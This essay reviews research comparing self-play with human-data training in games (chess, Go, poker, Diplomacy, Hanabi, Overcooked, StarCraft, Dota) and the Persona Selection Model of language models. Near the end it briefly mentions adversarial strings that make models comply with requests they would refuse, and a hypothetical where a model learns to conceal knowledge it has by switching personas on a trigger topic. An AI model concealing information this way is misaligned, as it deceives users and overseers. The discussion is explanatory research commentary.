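Some of AlphaZero's strong preferences seem to be accidents. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can respond to White's bishop by attacking it with a pawn or by bringing out a knight. Many experts today consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. This disagreement suggests that the preferences arose by chance, though a researcher with only one of the networks might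 have concluded that AlphaZero had found a flaw in the other move.

### Is a readable concept one the network uses?

A probe shows that a concept correlates with a network's activations, but not that the network relies on the concept when it chooses a move. In AlphaZero, for example, McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's measure of *imbalance*, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from the early blocks but not the last one. The measure also contributed almost nothing to their predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation.

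To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its choice of move changes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with Leela in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replacing parts of its network with simpler components and intervening on them. In a case study, they found pathways that corresponded to recognisable tactical considerations. They also found that Leela works on possibilities in parallel, whereas a human player mostly calculates one line at a time. Familiar ideas can thus affect a self-taught program's moves even if the program combines them differently from a person.

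*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that other researchers have found similar structure. One group found that Leela's network had learned to look ahead. Another researcher studied a small version of Maia-3, which learned from people, and traced its tendency to avoid aimless knight moves to a single component.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws a more dramatic conclusion, describing the later layers of a chess network as drifting towards "alien representations". The network has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without any search. The researchers probed it for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and strong posts for knights. Their best method recognised most themes 80 to 85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but only 50 to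 65% of the time by layer 15, which is not far above guessing.

This network learned to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), so anything alien about it did not come from self-play. A concept can also fade without a strange one replacing it. The last layers have to turn an assessment of the position into a choice of move, and they may drop information that is no longer needed. McGrath and colleagues found that many of the concepts they tested leveled off or declined in AlphaZero's later blocks, and suggested that these blocks were either selecting moves or computing something the tested concepts did not cover.

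Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Probes fitted to ordinary chess recognised knight posts in 72% of cases, compared with 84% in ordinary positions. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. The fault could equally lie in the probes, which were not fitted to such positions. Small samples are also a problem here. The most flexible probe had access to the most activity in each layer but scored lowest, 57 to 67% in ordinary chess, as expected if it was trained on too few examples.

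### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so they can't tell us whether AlphaZero has others. McGrath and colleagues also sorted the activations into recurring patterns without using any human labels, and most of the patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues tried to find new concepts there and teach them to people. They looked for plans, which unfold over several moves, and proceeded as follows:

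1. They selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The better version would score only about 61% against the other, so these positions should involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search liked best and compared it with worse lines that branched off at various points.
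3. They looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that scored the best line above the worse ones at every step: v · z(best) ≥ v · z(worse), where v · z is the same kind of weighted sum that a probe uses. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
4. Of all the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + … This makes most of the weights zero and leaves a short description of what the good lines have in common.

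An all-zero list would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to require some margin between the two scores. The problem is *convex*, which means that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so a computer can reliably find it. The result is a *concept vector*, which comes with a set of positions in which AlphaZero's plan fits it, but no name or description.

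Most of the vectors were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student network to copy the final version's moves in some of those positions, then tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They learned as much about the concept from 50 passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

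To test for novelty, the researchers fed AlphaZero's network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and recorded the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the earlier filter, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates passed both.

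The novelty test compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, so it doesn't measure what people understand. If a grandmaster understood an idea but rarely got a chance to use it, the test would still count it as new. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions and the human games produced 7,857, about 5% fewer.

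### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or final stage and counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

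| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

All four players improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which would make the evidence of improvement overwhelming. But if each concept counts as one observation, and scores change only by whole puzzles, that mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, but it is much less certain, and the 13 results came from only four people.

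What the grandmasters learned is harder to determine. Schut and colleagues report no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions before taking the same final test, although they made this comparison with the student networks. Without such a group, the gains could come from a general lesson that the natural move in these puzzles is wrong and a strange one is worth looking for. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for unobvious moves routinely. That may reduce the effect of such a lesson, but someone who has just got all 12 puzzles wrong has a good reason to change approach. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

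Before the lesson, some of the best players in the world agreed with AlphaZero on only a quarter of the puzzles. This is weak evidence about chess in general, because the researchers chose positions where even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. But it does show that a program can play ordinary moves for most of a game and still differ sharply from the best human players in a few positions.

One puzzle illustrates the difference. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to attack a knight, which invited Black to drive the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine pawns, for a bishop and a knight worth six between them, and continue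 bringing out pieces. White then stands better, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

Every part of this plan has a name in chess books. Players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, though usually for an immediate attack. The grandmasters still missed this plan, and they called some of AlphaZero's ideas new and "not natural". Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known principles in unfamiliar ways. They suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position and stop considering the others. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to material than people do and to switch more readily from one side of the board to the other.

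The best evidence from chess is of familiar ideas used in unfamiliar ways. The method used to find them could hardly have detected anything much stranger, because it kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and a concept could then raise a grandmaster's score only if a person could learn it from four puzzles.

Schut and colleagues also propose a reason for the difference that doesn't involve concepts. AlphaZero learned to find the best move against an opponent as good as itself. People play other people, and may do better with a move that exploits an opponent who is weaker, tired or short of time.

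## What happens when success depends on how other people play?

In chess and Go, training only against an equal does little harm, because an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat. In games with several players or a shared goal, a strategy that does very well with copies of itself can do badly with people.

### Why self-play is safe in two-player contests

Game theorists call a list of strategies, one for each player, a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each option a third of the time. If self-play settles on a strategy, the result is an equilibrium or close to one, because otherwise training would keep improving the strategy.

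Chess, Go and two-player poker are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by being the only one to switch strategies. So if a program plays its part of an equilibrium and its opponent switches, the opponent can't gain and the switch can't hurt the program. On average, the program will do at least as well against anyone, including people it has never played, as it would against an opponent who kept to the equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019) add that two players can work out different equilibria separately and still be in equilibrium when they play each other.

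This guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and real programs merely approximate one, which is how KataGo could lose to the ring trick.

The argument fails with three or more players. An opponent might gain nothing by switching strategies but still shift points from the program to another player. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently calculates an equilibrium and takes their own place in it, the players will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced.

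A shared goal causes problems even with two players, because a partner's mistake hurts both of them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent chooses a move that should earn 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for a perfect partner and chooses a move that should earn 8 points, but it gets 1 when the person errs.

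### Two drivers

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and score 1. Otherwise they crash and score 0. If the other driver keeps right with probability q, keeping right scores q on average and keeping left scores 1 − q.

In self-play the other driver is a copy, so q is the program's own probability of keeping right. Suppose its random starting weights make q 0.48. Keeping left then scores 0.52 and keeping right 0.48, so training makes keeping left more likely. This increases the advantage of keeping left, until the program always keeps left. If q had started at 0.52, the program would have ended up always keeping right. Either way it gets the maximum score of 1 with itself, and further self-play will not make it switch sides.

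In a country where 98% of drivers keep right, the left-keeping program scores 0.02 on average. Two programs from separate training runs do better with each other, but only because they pick the same side half the time by chance. Jacob and colleagues give the real example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human custom whatever solution it might have found by itself.

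The program has learned a different *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if the others follow it too. One way to tell a convention from a better strategy is to put one newcomer who uses it among people who play as usual. If the newcomer does better than they do, the strategy is better in its own right. A driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right fails this test, although driving would be just as safe in a country where everyone kept left.

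In an in-between case, keeping left would be slightly safer, so two left-keepers would score 1.1. Everyone would gain by switching together, but the first driver to switch would still crash.

### Poker

The two-player guarantee does not extend to six-player poker, but self-play worked there anyway. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned no-limit Texas hold'em by self-play, without any human games. After each practice hand, the training procedure calculated how much more the other available actions would have won, and made the better ones more likely. Training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 on rented computers. During matches, Pluribus used search to refine its strategy, but it did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

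Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million at poker, played in rotating groups of five against one copy of Pluribus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days under fixed aliases, so they could study how each opponent played. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 big blinds per thousand hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand). Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate, but the standard error was 25, so the true rate could plausibly be from about zero to nearly 100. In a second match, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 32 big blinds per thousand with a standard error of 15. Together the matches are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these players, but they don't show by how much.

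Pluribus's strategy matched that of professionals on *limping*, which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. The usual advice is that only the player in the small blind, who has already paid half that amount, should limp. Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped.

Pluribus used *donk betting* far more often than professionals do. In donk betting, a player ends one round by calling (matching someone else's bet) and then opens the next round with a bet. Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed Pluribus with Facebook, says most players avoid this as a weak move.

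Pluribus passed the newcomer test as the only program at a table of professionals. That result reflects its whole strategy, so it doesn't show that donk bets helped. Darren Elias, one of the professionals in the second match, thought the program's main strength was varying its play at random. In AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), he says that people try to do this too, but most can't do it consistently. Some of the program's advantage may therefore have come from carrying out a human strategy better than humans can.

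Poker probably suits self-play because its players have little reason to cooperate. A bet doesn't need anyone else's agreement to work.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players can hardly win without each other's help. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another unit, even one that belongs to a different player, so temporary alliances are valuable. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and can signal only through their orders.

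Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tried it on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. Although DORA was superhuman, a program trained only to exploit it beat it about 90% of the time.

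Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another in the full seven-player game. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3% of the points. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
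| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Newcomers fail in every row, as we would expect if each group had its own convention. The last two rows are the strongest evidence because both versions of DORA learned by the same method from different random starts. A difference in skill therefore cannot explain why each did badly among copies of the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest how success in Diplomacy can depend on how other people play. Two allies may be able to attack a third player with either one's unit while the other's supports it. Both plans work, but a support order has to match the attack exactly, so the joint attack will fail if a player has learned only one plan and the ally always uses the other.

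Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave to their units. Their method, piKL, searches for an equilibrium in which every player incurs a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitates people. The program therefore plans for opponents and allies who behave roughly as people do. With a fairly strong penalty, it predicted human orders as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it still scored about 5% higher than search without one and predicted human orders about 6% better. The higher score probably came from no longer relying on replies that people don't make.

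*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* extends the penalty to self-play training. Its program, Diplodocus, trains with players whose penalties vary at random, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue points. In real games, Diplodocus uses a low penalty for its own orders, but its search still models the other players as this mixture. It can therefore look for the best response to human-like play without having to play like a human itself.

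The developers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The tournament also included two other programs, one of which, BRBot, was trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play.

| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
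|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the penalties used in training. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, as its developers acknowledge, but the gap between it and DORA is large. DORA was about average in this field, although it had beaten top players at the two-player version.

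Three expert players also judged some of the games without knowing which program had played. One thought that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to allow for their vindictiveness. As Turkey, it kept acting as if Russia would not attack. We would expect these faults from a program that had played only against copies of itself. But the experts also saw poor tactics and avoidable blunders, so an unfamiliar convention was not DORA's only problem.

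All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program. One described Diplodocus-Low as "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like", saying it signalled alliances as people do but made some unexpected moves that were better than a person's. This is the clearest description of a program that keeps human conventions where they are needed and departs from human play where that works better. But another expert called the same version very weak.

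### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score of up to 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and must play the cards of each colour in order. Three wrong plays end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards, but the number of hints is limited.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 networks with a leading self-play method. Each averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself, but pairs of different networks averaged 2.5. In one such pair, the networks had learned different but equally sensible meanings for a hint of the fifth colour. The first network used it to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

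The Other-Play method trains a program to avoid choices that a stranger could not guess. One example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play picks one of the nine and scores 1 with itself, but two separately trained programs will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Self-play would never choose the tenth lever, but strangers should both pull it because it is the only one that stands out.

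In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colour names separately for each partner during training, so a secret code that depends on a particular colour stops working. Some codes survive, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two programs.

| | With itself | With separately trained networks | With people |
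|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play program | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| Other-Play program | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 |

The figures for Other-Play with itself and with other networks are averages over 12 networks. The researchers chose the best partner among those 12 for the test with people. The other networks in the Other-Play row also had more varied designs, so the figures in the middle column are not directly comparable.

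People used up all three mistakes in 85% of games with the self-play program and 45% with the Other-Play program. The study was small, but the Other-Play program scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. The self-play program scored 20.99 points with other runs of the same design, far more than the networks that averaged 2.5 together, but it did not do as well with people. Programs that agree with one another may therefore still share a convention that no person knows.

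Other-Play cannot help the two drivers. If training swaps left and right at random, every strategy scores 0.5, because nothing in the rules distinguishes one side from the other. People chose a side by custom, and a program has to learn that custom from them. Language is also a matter of custom, and the Diplodocus paper points out that a program trained from scratch in a game with free communication would almost certainly not end up using English.

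### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They compared programs trained with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar programs, to one trained to partner an imitation of human play. The self-trained programs did very well together but much worse with a separate imitation of people. With 60 real people, the program trained on human play again did best overall, but by a smaller margin.

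Some of the trouble seemed to come from clashing conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained programs usually expected everyone to move in the same direction for a given task, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the other. Real people learned to work around such habits, which may be why the gap was smaller with them. The researchers had also excluded 41 games, many of them with people who deliberately got in the program's way. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

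*OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty of playing with strangers in the original game to gaps in training. Two copies of a program follow the same routine every time, so they never encounter most of the situations that a stranger can create. When a stranger does something unexpected, the program may respond poorly, even if the situation doesn't require a shared convention.

Carroll and colleagues had suspected that training in many different kitchens might help, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program learned only by self-play, but in kitchens drawn from billions of possible layouts, so a routine tied to one layout was little use. When playing with real people, it scored higher than programs trained with a varied population of partners, and participants rated it above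 all the alternatives. So at least some of the behaviour that looks alien in self-trained programs can come from training in too few environments.

### The newest results

The best recent result with real people and no human training data comes from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which trains a program with a variety of imperfect partners. In a study with 40 participants, it scored higher in Overcooked than the comparison methods, by far too much to attribute to chance. But the study used the original version of the game, where conventions seem to matter least. Conventions matter a great deal in Hanabi, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes smooth coordination with people in that game as still an open problem.

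Language models have since made rapid progress on cooperating with strangers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that would play a game well with independently written programs. The models could test their code only by having it play with itself. In one kitchen of the harder OvercookedV2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with themselves and 36 with separately trained partners. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 with independently written partners. In another kitchen, where partners have to establish a convention as they play, the self-play agents' score fell from 145 with themselves to −81 with new partners, while programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172.

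For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use, then used the resulting programs to guide self-play. They tested this method with stand-ins for human players, including bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. It scored higher with the bots than earlier methods did. They did not test the programs with people.

During the task, the models had no record of people playing these games to copy, but they had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Hu and colleagues mention an old puzzle about two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People can often solve it because they share an idea of which places are obvious. Language models may have learned many such shared ideas from human writing, including which side of the road to drive on.

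## Does starting from human data keep a system close to human strategy?

A language model starts outcome training with shared human ideas, which the training might preserve or replace. Two 2019 programs for competitive video games give a first indication. AlphaStar started from records of human games, while OpenAI Five started from random weights.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act at the same time, and each sees only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step of a game that lasts thousands of steps.

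Learning such a game from random play would be very hard. If a good plan takes 100 correct decisions in a row, a policy that makes each one correctly 10% of the time will complete the plan once in 10¹⁰⁰ games, so in practice it will never earn the reward that would reinforce the plan. A policy that makes each one correctly 95% of the time will complete it about once in 170 games. Trying a half-learned plan can also produce worse results than not trying it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that fights well on the ground. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, its results get worse, so training discourages it from building them.

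DeepMind therefore started with imitation. It trained a network on 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This network alone ranked above 84% of players. Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Human data influenced this stage in four ways:

1. AlphaStar started with the weights of the imitation network.
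2. A KL penalty held it near that network.
3. In some games, it received a plan from a human game as an extra input. The plan included the first 20 buildings and units that the player had made.
4. It sometimes earned extra reward for following that plan.

The extra reward means AlphaStar was not trained on outcomes alone. In its official matches against people, though, it received no plan and could choose its own strategy.

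AlphaStar practised against a league of almost 900 current and earlier versions of itself. The league began only with programs that had learned by imitating human players (DeepMind, 2019). Some later versions trained only to find AlphaStar's weaknesses, much like the adversary that beat KataGo. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the official game server.

To see how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with less of it and rated them on the Elo scale.

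| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human plans as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, so the version without human data had learned very little. These tests used one map, one race and limited training, so they don't show that self-play could never work in StarCraft.

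Reinforcement learning added 464 points to imitation with a KL penalty that kept the system near human play, but only 84 without it. The 380-point difference corresponds to winning about 90% of games. Vinyals and colleagues explain that human data kept a wide variety of strategies in use during training. Without the penalty, a program can settle early on a few strategies and stop trying the others.

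These ratings measure strength, not resemblance to people. One hint of resemblance is that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its ability to select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data.

DeepMind also imposed limits that would make almost any program play more like a person. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and reacted with a delay. These limits ruled out strategies that depended on inhuman speed, regardless of the data AlphaStar had learned from.

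### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one *hero*, who earns gold and experience by fighting. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a copy of the same network. It learned by self-play, without human games or search. OpenAI (2019) reports that it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months.

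In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games out of three against a team of players from the 99.95th percentile. OpenAI (2018) reported that it lost the third after the audience deliberately gave it a bad selection of heroes. Later that month it lost two games to top players at The International, the game's world championship. In April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, two games to none.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This counts games that people abandoned as wins, but without them the figure is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. Public play is a weaker test than the one KataGo failed, because nobody trained a program to exploit OpenAI Five.

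OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but its developers gave it a good deal of human knowledge in other ways. They based its reward mostly on measures players use to judge their progress, such as kills, deaths and the value of what they own. Starting from random play, it learned much more easily from these frequent rewards than it would have from a single reward at the end of the game. The developers used scripts to choose which items to buy. They also simplified the game, limiting it to 17 of its 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once.

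OpenAI (2018) tested how much the detailed reward mattered in a one-against-one version of the game. A program whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost took about ten times as long to train, and it reached the level of semi-professionals but not that of OpenAI's best program. An outcome reward was therefore enough to learn this simpler game well, but no such result exists for the program that beat OG.

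Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), an analysis for Dota players, judged that OpenAI Five had mostly converged on the strategies people had developed over 15 years. For example, it repeatedly gave up the part of the map that was easiest for it to defend to attack the equivalent part of the opponent's side. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz, a former professional, said he had learned it from a professional team after eight years of play.

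Berner and colleagues report that its play also became more human-like as it improved. Early versions favoured large group fights and had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later ones avoided fights when they were losing and gathered resources instead, as people do. In chess, Leela also matched human moves more often as it grew stronger.

But some of its habits struck players as odd:

- It moved heroes around the map constantly, while people mostly keep them in assigned areas.
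- It divided gold and experience more evenly. Human teams usually let a few heroes take most of the gold.
- It often paid to bring dead heroes back immediately. Dotabuff says that in a human player this is usually a sign of frustration.
- It attacked with badly wounded heroes and used powerful abilities at once, where people would be more cautious or save them for later.

Not all of these ideas were new. Dotabuff recalls that the team CDEC moved its heroes in a similar way in 2015 and finished second at The International. Attacking with a wounded hero may be wise only for a player who can calculate very precisely how much damage the hero will take. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step, whereas people have to click through menus and around the map to find it. A strategy that is right for the program can therefore be wrong for a person who understands the game equally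 well.

Other differences came from weaknesses. OpenAI Five valued the hero Earthshaker less than people do because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities. Berner and colleagues also think the hand-built reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style. Rewards for kills and wealth might encourage it to revive heroes quickly even when that isn't the best way to win.

OpenAI was surprised that OpenAI Five could play alongside people after training only with copies of itself. Human testers said they felt supported by their computer teammates. This evidence is informal, but it contrasts with results from Hanabi, where self-trained programs used private codes that confused human partners. In Dota, a teammate can often help by joining a fight already under way, which requires no shared code.

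OpenAI Five shows that a program can resemble people without copying their games. The demands of the game, or a reward designed by people who play it, can lead to many of the same strategies. We can't tell how much AlphaStar's human starting point affected its style by comparing it with OpenAI Five, because the games and rewards were different. The clearest evidence from AlphaStar is that it needed human data to find good strategies in the training time available.

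### A character learned from text

Language models need to start from human data even more than AlphaStar did, because a network that produces random text will almost never solve a hard mathematics problem. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome rewards without first being fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning, began as a base model trained on human text.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that starting from human data has a lasting effect on how AI assistants behave. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say, so pre-training teaches it to imitate a huge range of characters, called *personas*. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what the finished system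 does.

On this view, training a model to give a certain reply makes it more like the kind of character who would give that reply. This can explain, for example, why a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. None of the training examples were about states, but a person who uses those bird names is more likely to have lived in that period.

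Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas explain most of an assistant's behaviour. The first is that post-training may be mainly *elicitation*, bringing out abilities the model already has. A base model trained on both good and bad code can write either. Post-training makes it write good code more consistently, which is easier than teaching it to program. If post-training teaches the model little, most of what it does must come from pre-training.

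Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text. In another, small models that trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. The argument also has a gap, because even if post-training only brings out existing abilities, it could bring out very rare ones or combine common ones in ways that no person does.

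The second reason is that reusing a persona is the simplest way for a model to do what it is trained to do. Developers mostly train assistants to behave as a helpful, knowledgeable person might, so a model that can already imitate people pursuing goals only needs to adjust an existing character. Neural networks also probably tend to adapt what they have learned rather than replace it. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. AlphaGo Zero had no characters to reuse, so its ability to pursue a goal had to come from reinforcement learning.

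This argument is strongest when developers reward a way of behaving, such as being polite or admitting uncertainty. When they reward outcomes instead, the task determines whether a human-like character is still the simplest way to succeed.

A human-like character could still solve problems in unusual ways. Marks and colleagues predict that the Assistant will have human-like intentions, but they don't predict that it will find the same proof as a mathematician or search through possibilities in the same order.

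### Mistakes that people don't make

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that fit no obvious character. They have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said the equation was correct. Some nearly nonsensical strings of text can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

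Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to poor imitation. They compare the model to a novelist whose character gets the boiling point of water wrong. The novelist may want the character to be mistaken, or may not know the right answer, but neither suggests that the novelist has stopped writing a character. If the wrong numbers were a coded message to the reader, however, the text would have some other purpose.

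Flawed imitation is a reasonable explanation for miscounted letters, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be a bad imitation of a human one. One way to test it is to check whether the behaviour earns reward. A flaw in the imitation should have no particular tendency to raise the score, and further training should often remove it. If an inhuman habit raises the score and becomes more common with training, the reward is a better explanation.

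Another experiment suggests that post-training changes more than the Assistant's replies. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message instead of replying as the Assistant. The user was about to flip a coin to choose between an easy probability problem (heads) and working out how to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text the model writes, but they agree that the result rules out the most extreme view, in which the finished model only predicts what would be likely in its pre-training text.

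They also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. For example, a model might be able to imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers reward it both for being well informed and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to imitate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer, so no character lies, but the system as a whole conceals information it has. Every sentence would sound human, and only the pattern of switching would be strange. Similarly, AlphaZero's most unusual chess plans combined familiar ideas in new ways.

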